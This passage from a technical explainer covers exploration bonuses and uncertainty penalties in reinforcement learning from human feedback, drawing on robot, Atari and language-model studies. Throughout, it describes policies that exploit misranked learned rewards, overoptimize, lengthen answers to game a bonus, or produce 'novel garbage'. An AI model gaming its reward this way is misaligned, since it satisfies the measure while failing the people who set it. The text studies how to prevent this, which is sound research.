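The experiments used MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A program labelled the clips according to each task's true reward. The table shows the average success rate over five runs at the smaller of the two label budgets tested for each task.

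| Task | Comparisons | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

Across both budgets, RUNE did better in 12 of the 14 comparisons and tied at 100% in the other two. But each setting had only five runs, so the results depend heavily on chance. For example, the 80% for closing a door without RUNE comes from four runs that always succeeded and one that always failed. With RUNE, one run in five still failed completely at unlocking a door.

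Liang, Shu and colleagues also tried bonuses for rare situations, for prediction error and for disagreement about the next situation. Policies learned faster with any of these bonuses than with none, and fastest with RUNE. On a door-opening task, they compared the learned reward with the true reward on random behaviour and found that the learned reward was more accurate with RUNE. This result is the most relevant to misranking because it suggests that the bonus led the policy to behaviour worth labelling. Every experiment included new labels for at least part of training, so the results don't show how RUNE would perform with a frozen reward model.

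Disagreement between the networks reveals only the errors they don't share. In the simulated walker example, the reward model weights speed and uprightness, but the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. Three networks with weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) fit the comparisons equally well, but they score the fast crawl 6, 3 and 0. The standard deviation is about 2.4, so the policy gets a bonus for crawling, and a few dozen comparisons with the walk are then enough to settle how the crawl should be scored. But if the fitting procedure penalises large weights, all three networks end up with weights of (1, 1) and score the crawl 3. The bonus is then zero, even if people care only about speed and the crawl should score 6.

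Networks that start from different random weights can still make the same errors, because they have the same design and learn from the same labels. If people prefer clips in which a gripper only appears to grasp an object, all three networks can learn that preference and agree. The labelling program in the MetaWorld experiments always had access to the true reward, so those experiments could not reveal this weakness. Subtracting the disagreement from the reward, to steer the policy away from uncertain behaviour, would miss the same errors.

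### Optimism inside reward fitting

Engineers can also build the bonus into the fitting of the reward model. Many reward functions usually fit the comparisons about equally well, and *optimistic preference learning* chooses one under which the policy could earn a high reward. It minimises

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) - \kappa\,\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(\tau)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big\}.$$

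The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The maximum is the highest value any policy could reach on the usual training objective with this reward function, and κ sets the weight given to optimism.

In the walker example, suppose neither weight can be negative. The optimistic fit then puts all the weight on speed, because this gives the crawl its highest possible score, 6. The policy tries crawling, people compare the crawl with the walk, and the next fit uses their answers. The policy has found something valuable if the crawl is as good as its score, and otherwise the labels lower the score. Without that round of labels, the method would have picked the reward function that is easiest to exploit of all those that fit the data.

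*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proved that this formula can fail to produce any exploration. In the derivation of the exponential tilt, each score is the sum of β log(π\*/π₀), which determines the best policy π\*, and β log Z, which is the same for every rollout. The maximum in the optimistic formula equals β log Z, which cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss because it is the same for every rollout. A neural network can therefore increase the bonus by adding the same amount to every score, and training with the bonus leads to the same policies as training without it. The bonus worked in the walker example only because a fall always scores 0, which prevents the model from raising every score together.

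With some penalties that measure distance from the starting policy differently from KL, the bonus does affect the policy, but in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues proved that it pushes hardest towards answers the starting policy already gives often. In language-model experiments with two such penalties, the bonus lowered the win rate against the starting model in three of four cases.

Earlier methods based on the formula still had some success. Their practical versions used approximations that reduce the probability of typical answers, which encourages a policy to try others. Li and colleagues turned this into a general method whose bonus is provably larger for answers that the starting policy rarely gives. In tests that used a KL penalty, and a reward model in place of human annotators, three versions of the bonus raised the win rate from 78.4% to 79.7–81.0% for one language model and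 from 73.1% to 74.3–75.0% for another.

The gain was larger where good answers were rare. In another experiment, the researchers removed every mathematics problem that the starting model could solve within two attempts, and used a program to check answers to the rest. After training on these harder problems, models with the bonus solved about 62% to 63% of test problems within 16 attempts, compared with 57% without it. The checking program can't be exploited in the ways a learned reward can. The method uses rarity under the starting policy as a stand-in for uncertainty, so with a learned reward it would encourage the spin as much as the cartwheel until someone labelled them.

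### The cost in comparisons

Even when a policy explores, comparing its new answers with poor ones reveals little about which new answers are better. Suppose a poor answer has a true reward of 0, a good one 8 and an excellent one 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the poor answer beats the good one about once in 3,000 comparisons and the excellent one about once in 22,000, so telling the good and excellent answers apart this way would take thousands of labels. In direct comparisons, the excellent answer beats the good one 88% of the time, so a few dozen labels are enough.

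Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify this as the reason why the guarantees for earlier methods require a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. Their method, SE-POPO, makes two changes. Its bonus depends on the predicted probability that the policy's answer beats a comparison answer, which can't exceed 1, instead of on the reward. The method also replaces the policy that supplies the comparison answers at regular intervals, using the improved policy from the interval before. Even a weak comparison policy is enough to find one that is better by a fixed amount, so the number of intervals needed is only about as large as the reward range. The total number of comparisons is then at most of the order of

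$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. R_max is the range of the true reward, d is the number of features in a linear model of people's preferences, and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. With probability 1 − δ, the resulting policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible.

Doubling the reward range multiplies this bound by 128, which is still steep, but it would roughly square an exponential bound. The proof also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the KL penalty becomes very weak as the data grow. If the policy finds an exploit between two rounds of labelling, a weak penalty does little to restrain it.

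In practice, SE-POPO's improvement was modest. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human annotators. On new prompts like those used in training, SE-POPO's win rate was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier optimistic method and 72.4% with no bonus. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge and corrects for response length, the scores were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1% respectively.

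A separate experiment without a bonus tested which policy should supply the answers being compared. When the starting policy supplied one answer in each pair, the rewards of the trained model's answers hardly changed between the second and third rounds, but the model kept improving when the current policy supplied both.

As a side effect of the bonus, SE-POPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 4% longer than those of the model trained without it. Chen and colleagues explain that lowering the probability of typical answers gives the policy an incentive to write longer ones. The effect was small, but it means that a policy can exploit an exploration bonus too.

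### Limiting a bonus

An exploration bonus can reward bad behaviour, so several methods restrict it. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduces CD-RLHF, which adds a bonus to a learned reward to make a language model's answers more varied. Two small networks predict how the model's internal representation of the text will change with the next token, and their prediction error is the bonus. CD-RLHF sets the bonus to zero whenever the model picks its most likely token, so only about 20% of tokens can earn it.

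When Sun and colleagues extended the bonus to every token in a summarisation task, the reward model's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.88, and the summaries did not become more varied. With the gate, one of their models scored 0.95, compared with 0.90 without any bonus, and its summaries were more varied. These scores came from the same reward model that trained the policy, so they could not be used to detect exploitation. As an outside check, GPT-4 rated four models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of general questions. The ratings rose for all four, by 0.1 to 0.5 points out of 10.

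The reward model in these experiments was frozen, so adding a bonus without new labels doesn't always make a policy worse. The researchers gave the bonus a small weight and kept a KL penalty, and an unusual word in a summary is presumably harmless more often than an unusual movement of a robot or an animated body. The gate doesn't protect against misranking, because it selects unlikely tokens whether or not they are good.

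The CDE method of Dai and colleagues limits the size of the bonus instead. It uses a *verifiable* reward, meaning that a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Let B be the average surprise of an answer, calculated as the mean of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the policy gave each token. The total reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{c},\ \alpha B\Big),$$

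where r is the original reward, α rescales the surprise, ω_t is a weight that decreases during training, and c sets the cap. Dai and colleagues introduced the cap because an unlimited bonus might lead the policy to write surprising but poor answers.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with c = 4 and ω_t = 1. With the bonus, correct answers earn between 1 and 1.25, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.75. Even the most surprising wrong answer therefore earns less than any correct one. Among the wrong answers, those the policy was confident about earn the least.

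This bonus raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. The best schedule kept the bonus high early on and then removed it abruptly, whereas a constant weight left the average at 48.2%. In a second version, several networks estimate the future reward of an unfinished answer, and their disagreement provides the bonus. With four estimates, this version raised the average from 46.5% to 48.5%.

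The same cap could do harm with a learned reward, because it grows with the size of the score. In the motion example, with c = 2 and ω_t = 1, the bonus is capped at 0.15 for the cartwheel and 0.30 for the spin. If both bonuses reached their caps, the spin would go from 3.3 to 6 times as common as the cartwheel at tilt strength 4. The cap also depends on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary in a reward model fitted to comparisons.

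*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, October 2026) introduces ExpDis, which trains a separate copy of the model, the *explorer*, with the bonus and never applies it to the final policy. The method also uses a verifiable reward for mathematics. The bonus is based on random network distillation, and only correct solutions earn it. When the researchers gave it to every solution, training became unstable because the explorer could raise its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage".

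A filter then removes every solution that is wrong, too long or stuck in a repetitive loop, and keeps the shortest remaining solution to each problem. The final policy learns from at most 500 of these solutions and then trains with a reward for correctness alone, so it can use what the explorer found without ever being rewarded for novelty.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. All the training runs in it used the same number of reinforcement learning updates.

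| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4% | 61.1% | 28.0% |
| Correctness reward only | 45.6% | 62.6% | 29.6% |
| Bonus added directly | 45.1% | 62.2% | 29.2% |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9% | 64.7% | 32.2% |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.8% | 66.5% | 34.8% |

Adding the bonus directly slightly reduced accuracy in mathematics compared with training on correctness alone. It also pushed scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following below those of the starting model. The reward checked only mathematics, so training could not detect or repair this damage. Dai and colleagues improved their results by directly adding a different kind of bonus with a decaying weight, but without the decay they saw no average gain either.

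The gain depended on the filter. On one competition benchmark, the smallest model scored 52.8% with the full method, 49.8% when it learned from unfiltered solutions, and 50.1% when trained on correctness alone.

That filter relies on a program with access to the right answer. If a learned reward model did the filtering, it would rank the spin above the cartwheel, and the final policy would learn the same misranking. People could label the explorer's rollouts instead. This would show labellers unfamiliar behaviour without encouraging the final policy to produce it, but Punjwani and Goldblum did not test this version.

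### Labels that reward exploration

People who label clips can also try to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the policy seems to be heading somewhere useful. In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues told annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the labels still favoured clips in which the policy appeared to explore in particular directions. As a result, the policy got trapped in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, which the researchers call "reward pits".

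Suppose an annotator prefers clips in which the character walks towards an unexplored door. The reward model learns to give a high score to walking towards the door. The policy can then become trapped in front of it, because it can get more reward by repeatedly stepping back and approaching the door than by going through it. A count-based bonus would fade as the door became familiar, but the learned reward for approaching it lasts until new labels contradict it.

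Other attempts to guide the policy through labels went wrong in similar ways. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalize dying, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, and the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

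In all three games, policies trained on human labels scored clearly lower than those trained on labels from the game's own score. Misguided encouragement was one cause, but the annotators also made random mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels, which did particular damage in Montezuma's Revenge. In Beamrider, however, human labels worked better than labels from the game's score, probably because the annotators' guidance happened to help.

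Demonstrations were a more reliable way to introduce behaviour that the policy would not have found on its own. Ibarz and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate an expert's games, and in some experiments they also added automatic comparisons that always ranked the expert's clip above the policy's. With both, policies averaged about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye, the two games in which policies trained on comparisons alone had made no progress. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement. But demonstrations can only introduce behaviour that someone can already perform, and they can also make a policy perform worse. In Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly, policies did better without them.

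## Penalising behaviour the reward model is unsure about

Engineers can lower a behaviour's score where the reward model is uncertain, rather than adding a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour. Researchers call this *pessimism*. It suits a frozen reward model, because exploration can't correct the model's mistakes. Choosing the highest-scoring behaviour favours overestimates, and the more uncertain a score is, the more likely it is to be one of them. Penalising uncertain scores helps avoid exploiting these errors, but it also means missing some good behaviour.

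### Three ways to combine an ensemble

RUNE adds the disagreement among several reward models to the reward, and a pessimistic method can subtract it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of k reward models into one reward:

$$\underbrace{\bar r = \frac1k\sum_i \hat r_i}_{\text{mean}}, \qquad \underbrace{\min_i \hat r_i}_{\text{worst case}}, \qquad \underbrace{\bar r - c\,\frac1k\sum_i(\hat r_i-\bar r)^2}_{\text{mean minus a multiple of the variance}}.$$

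Suppose four reward models give a rollout 0.6 and a fifth gives it 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the worst case is 0.1. The variance is 0.04, so subtracting c times the variance from the mean, with c = 0.5, gives 0.48. One model with a large enough error can raise the mean, so using the mean alone is not pessimistic. Using the worst case prevents exploitation as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the rollout, but one model that wrongly gives a good rollout a low score is enough to suppress it.

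Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, where a large "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward. The 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better answer in pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the dataset, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They fitted five reward models to the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The reward models stayed frozen while the policy trained.

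With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and with noisy labels they were up to about 75% higher. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop it, which made the final policy significantly worse.

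With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy towards answers that some of the models probably overrated.

The worst-case rule requires the reward models' scores to share a zero point. The zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary and can differ from model to model and, for language models, from prompt to prompt. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', that model supplies the minimum for every answer and the rest of the ensemble has no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a loss term that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero.

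### One formula for bonuses and penalties

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the bonus and the penalty from the same expression. They treat a rollout's reward r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p over its possible values. Under the exponential tilt, a rollout with a known reward has its probability multiplied by e^(r/β), apart from a constant. When the reward is uncertain, one option is to average this factor over the possible rewards. The single score that would give the same factor is

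$$\tilde r_{\text{optimistic}} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

The exponential gives extra weight to the higher possible rewards, so this score is never below the mean.

For the pessimistic version, imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The adversary minimises

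$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p).$$

This is the policy's own training objective with the sign reversed. The algebra behind the exponential tilt therefore applies again, and the lowest value the adversary can reach is

$$\tilde r_{\text{pessimistic}} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the two scores simplify to

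$$\tilde r = \mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 and β = 0.25, the adjustment is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08. The optimistic score is 0.58 and the pessimistic score is 0.42. Halving β doubles the adjustment, so uncertainty changes the score more when the policy optimises the reward more strongly.

All three ensemble rules are special cases of the pessimistic formula. The score approaches the ensemble's mean as β grows, because the adversary has less freedom, and the ensemble's lowest score as β shrinks towards zero. If the ensemble's scores are normally distributed, the formula gives the variance rule, with c = 1/(2β).

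The scores from a real ensemble may not be normally distributed. The scores in the earlier example, four of 0.6 and one of 0.1, also have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, but at β = 0.25 the exact pessimistic score is 0.39, while the normal version gives 0.42. At β = 0.04 the normal version gives 0, which is below all five scores, while the exact formula gives 0.16. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

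Their paper is purely theoretical, and its proposed value of c can be far from those used in practice. With a KL weight of 0.01, the formula gives a c of 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.1 in one of their reinforcement learning experiments. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β to limit how far the policy moves and to set how much to distrust the reward, but they note that the two values can differ. The right amount of distrust depends on how closely the ensemble's disagreement matches its actual errors.

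### Turning curiosity into caution

Training several reward models is expensive. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model and a small extra network. Some exploration bonuses add a network's prediction error to the reward. Their method, *caution*, subtracts such an error from the score instead. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes answers to a set of training problems. Nobody has to mark them.
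2. The frozen reward model reads each answer, and the researchers record the activity in one of its internal layers.
3. A small network learns to predict this activity from the text. It becomes accurate on typical answers and remains inaccurate on unusual ones.
4. For a new problem, the language model samples N answers. Each gets the reward model's score minus a multiple of the squared prediction error, and the system returns the answer with the highest result.

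The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter language model and selected from up to 512 answers per problem. The small network learned only from GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. The other two test sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, contain harder problems. In the table, the first figure is the best accuracy at any N and the second is the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
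|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. On the harder sets, though, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The reward model evidently did harm there, and the penalty helped by weakening its influence.

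Accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0% when the small network predicted the reward model's own features, but at most 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network, as in random network distillation. Larger predictors matched the features more closely but led to worse selections, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

Yu and colleagues show a long, wrong answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 but the penalised score ranked 996th. The answer was also not in the required format. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty favouring correctly formatted answers.

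They also prove that caution beats best-of-N selection in a simplified setting. Each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the true and learned rewards are both weighted sums of those numbers. The true reward depends only on a small set of familiar features, which the learned reward weights correctly, so all of the learned reward's errors come from the remaining features. Under further conditions on the two networks, caution's advantage in true reward grows at least in proportion to √(log N), and its shortfall from the best available answer becomes negligible relative to that answer's reward. These assumptions rule out valuable novelty, because unfamiliar features never make an answer better and penalising them therefore sacrifices no benefit.

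### Training a pessimistic reward model

Engineers can also build pessimism into the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, introduce PET, which fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to minimise

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) + \kappa\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}\big[\hat r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\big[\hat r\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the usual loss on the human comparisons. The second is how much higher the reward model scores answers chosen by best-of-n selection than a reference policy's answers. PET is therefore the reverse of optimistic preference learning. Because the second term is a difference, lowering every score equally doesn't reduce it.

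At each step, the system samples several answers to each prompt, picks the one that the current reward model scores highest, and lowers that answer's score relative to the reference answer's. The comparison loss keeps the scores consistent with the human judgements.

In the simulated walker example, the comparisons allow the fast crawl any score from 0 to 6, while the brisk walk always scores 4. Suppose best-of-n selection reliably finds both and the reference policy only shuffles. Lowering the crawl's score to 4 then serves PET's objective, but lowering it further does not, because below 4 best-of-n selects the walk anyway. An ensemble whose members scored the crawl 6, 3 and 0 would give it a worst-case score of 0, the same as falling over.

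Xu and colleagues trained policies with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model judged how often their summaries beat ones written by people. The table shows this win rate, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

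PET prevented the collapse seen with the ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, and it let the policy move much further from its starting point. But the best result with PET was only 0.6 points above the best result without it. PET had a clearer advantage on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where policies scored 98.3% with PET and 91.8% with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. These scores came from the same sentiment measure that was used to produce the preference labels.

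A theorem in the paper guarantees that best-of-n selection with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as best-of-n selection with any other reward, provided that there are enough comparisons and they cover the behaviour selected using the other reward. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the true reward. The guarantee doesn't extend to good behaviour that the comparisons don't cover.

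### Outliers in a reward model's features

A reward model's internal features can also show when a policy is starting to exploit it. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model that compresses each answer into a small set of features. Its training objective keeps information that predicts people's preferences and discards the rest. The researchers then measure how far an answer's features s lie from those of the starting policy's answers:

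$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)},$$

where μ is the mean of the starting policy's features and Σ their covariance matrix. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for correlations, so an unusual combination of individually ordinary values can count as an outlier.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model had much larger distances than other answers. During training, the penalised reward is r̂ − γD, where γ sets the size of the penalty. Miao and colleagues also track the share of answers with distances so large that fewer than 1% of the starting policy's answers would exceed them if the features were normally distributed. Engineers can use a rise in this share as a signal to stop training, and tracking it requires no new human labels.

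One experiment compared the feature penalty with a KL penalty, using Llama 2 7B as the policy and the same reward model for both. On prompts that tested helpfulness, GPT-4 rated the answers from the policy trained with the feature penalty better 57% of the time and those from the policy trained with the KL penalty better 13% of the time, with the rest tied. On prompts that tested harmlessness, the margin was smaller, at 30% to 24%.

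The method depends on the special reward model, because exploiting answers did not stand out in the features of a standard one. GPT-4 labelled answers as exploiting the reward by looking for common patterns. Most other answers from the trained policies stayed close to the starting policy's in feature space, so the penalty did not seem to block ordinary improvement. The experiments don't show whether the penalty would apply to a good answer of an entirely new kind.

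### Good novelty and shared errors

In the motion example, suppose an ensemble agrees exactly on the three walks, but its scores for the good cartwheel and the limb-twisting spin each have a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.25, which is a tilt strength of 4, the normal formula adds or subtracts 0.5 for each rare motion. Adding 0.5 gives the same exploration bonus as in the earlier example.

| | Bonus | No adjustment | Penalty |
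|---|---|---|---|
| Gliding walk | 23.5% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Good cartwheel | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Limb-twisting spin | 10.6% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| **Share of good motion** | 45.9% | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| **Chance of a cartwheel in 100 rollouts** | 96% | 39% | 7% |

The penalty nearly eliminates the spin, but it suppresses the cartwheel just as strongly. It can even create a misranking. If the ensemble correctly gave the cartwheel an average score of 0.80, above both good and gliding walks, the penalty would lower that score to 0.30 and cut the cartwheel's share from 3.5% to 0.5%.

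The gliding walk becomes slightly more common under the penalty. The reward models all overrate it by the same amount, so there is no disagreement to penalise. The gliding walk would still dominate at stronger tilts, as it did without an ensemble.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in real reward models. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Models from the same pretraining run were more likely to overestimate the same answers.

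Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, the kind that Coste and colleagues used. Both kinds beat single reward models, but neither eliminated exploitation. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Policies trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in an ensemble rewarded these flaws, so combining their scores did not remove them.

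Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard result for J models whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ. Averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two. A higher correlation also reduces disagreement, so an ensemble can look more certain precisely because its members make the same mistakes.

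Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the ensemble's scores alone can reveal an error that all its members share. If every model gives the gliding walk 0.75, its true reward might be 0.75, or it might be 0.45 with every model 0.30 too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels. A single stronger judge is not quite enough, because its random errors look the same as errors shared by the whole ensemble, but two judges with independent errors avoid this problem.

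*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the reward models' errors average out to zero, training on an ensemble of them approaches the result of training on the true reward as the number of models grows. If the models share a bias, adding more models does not remove it.

Even when models don't share an error, their disagreement can be a poor measure of its size. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which a language reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. A penalty based on such estimates will sometimes suppress behaviour that the reward model scores correctly.

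### Choosing between a bonus and a penalty

Whether to penalise uncertainty depends first on whether people will label the new behaviour. Theoretical work generally recommends a penalty when they won't. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) works from a fixed set of comparisons and replaces each estimated reward with a cautious one that is very likely to be below the true value. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) considers repeated labelling. In each round, people compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and the algorithm refits the reward and adds a bonus for uncertainty before the next update. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) uses one method for both cases, biasing the fitted reward upwards when new labels will arrive and downwards when the data are fixed.

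As Chen and colleagues explain, a bonus deliberately overestimates uncertain rewards, so the new labels have to cover the unfamiliar behaviour. If people judge only rollouts from a penalised policy, a batch of 100 has a 7% chance of containing a cartwheel, and the cartwheel's low score will probably persist through many rounds of labelling.

Even when labels are available, a bad trial may do too much harm to justify exploring. Suppose an unfamiliar motion has a 10% chance of being better than the current one by 0.1 units of true reward per rollout, and the finished policy will produce 10,000 rollouts. Finding out whether it is better is worth about 0.1 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 100 units on average. If that takes ten trials, exploration is worthwhile as long as the loss from each trial, including the labelling effort, is less than 10 units. The loss from a fall is almost zero in a simulator but may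 be far more than 10 units for a physical robot, and an injury could outweigh any likely benefit.

Engineers can avoid much of this conflict if they can gather data with one policy and deploy another. The same ensemble can then supply a bonus for the exploring policy and a penalty for the deployed one. In the motion example, the explorer would produce enough cartwheels and spins for people to label, while the deployed policy would produce a spin only about twice in 1,000 rollouts. As the labels bring the reward models into agreement, both adjustments shrink, and the deployed policy can start using the cartwheel. Punjwani and Goldblum used a similar separate explorer, but they didn't test it with a learned reward.

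A system that learns only from its own users can't separate the two policies in this way. Every rollout that people judge also goes to a user, so users bear the consequences of bad trials.

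## Updating the reward model during training, and testing it by retraining

Bonuses and penalties change how a policy responds to uncertain scores, but correcting a wrong score takes new judgements. Labels collected during training are well suited to correcting exploits because people compare clips from the current policy. As an exploit becomes more common, it appears in more of those clips.

Suppose people compare random pairs of rollouts from the invented motion generator. At the start, only about 36 pairs in 1,000 contain one natural walk and one gliding walk. At a tilt strength of 8, when both walks are common, about 430 do. If people prefer the natural walk 60% of the time, it has roughly a 15% chance of winning no more than half of 36 comparisons, and almost no chance of winning no more than half of 430. So as the gliding walk becomes more common, the comparisons provide the evidence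 needed to lower its score.

By contrast, the policy learns to avoid the underrated cartwheel, so fewer and fewer clips show it. Labelling the current policy's clips therefore corrects scores that are too high much better than scores that are too low.

### When to label, what to compare and what to keep

Christiano and colleagues collected labels fastest at the beginning of training, when the reward model had few comparisons to learn from. On their robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from a policy with random weights. The labelling rate fell to half its initial value after 2 million time steps and to a third after 4 million. Lowering the rate saves labels but gives an exploit more time to spread between them. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human labellers, people labelled new clips about every six hours, so a policy could take about 1.2 million steps before anyone judged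 its latest behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most about which clip was better. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from this method and picked clips at random.

Which policies the clips come from may matter more. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe a grid world in which a simulated robot should water tomatoes by visiting their squares. A flawed hand-written reward function also rewards the robot for standing at a sprinkler. One method they tested learns a correction to this function from comparisons among the policy's own rollouts. All the rollouts headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones watered more of the three tomatoes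 on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward for those tomatoes' squares, and the policy kept returning to them. No rollout went near the other tomatoes, so the labels contained no evidence that they were worth watering. A method that compared the policy's rollouts with those of a different policy came close to the best possible result.

Engineers must also decide how long to keep old labels. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000, to give new labels enough weight, while Ibarz and colleagues kept them all. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this choice on language models over four rounds of labelling. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a large "gold" reward model picked the better answer to each. The researchers then fitted a new, smaller reward model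 to the latest labels only, to all labels so far, or to a fixed-size sample from every round.

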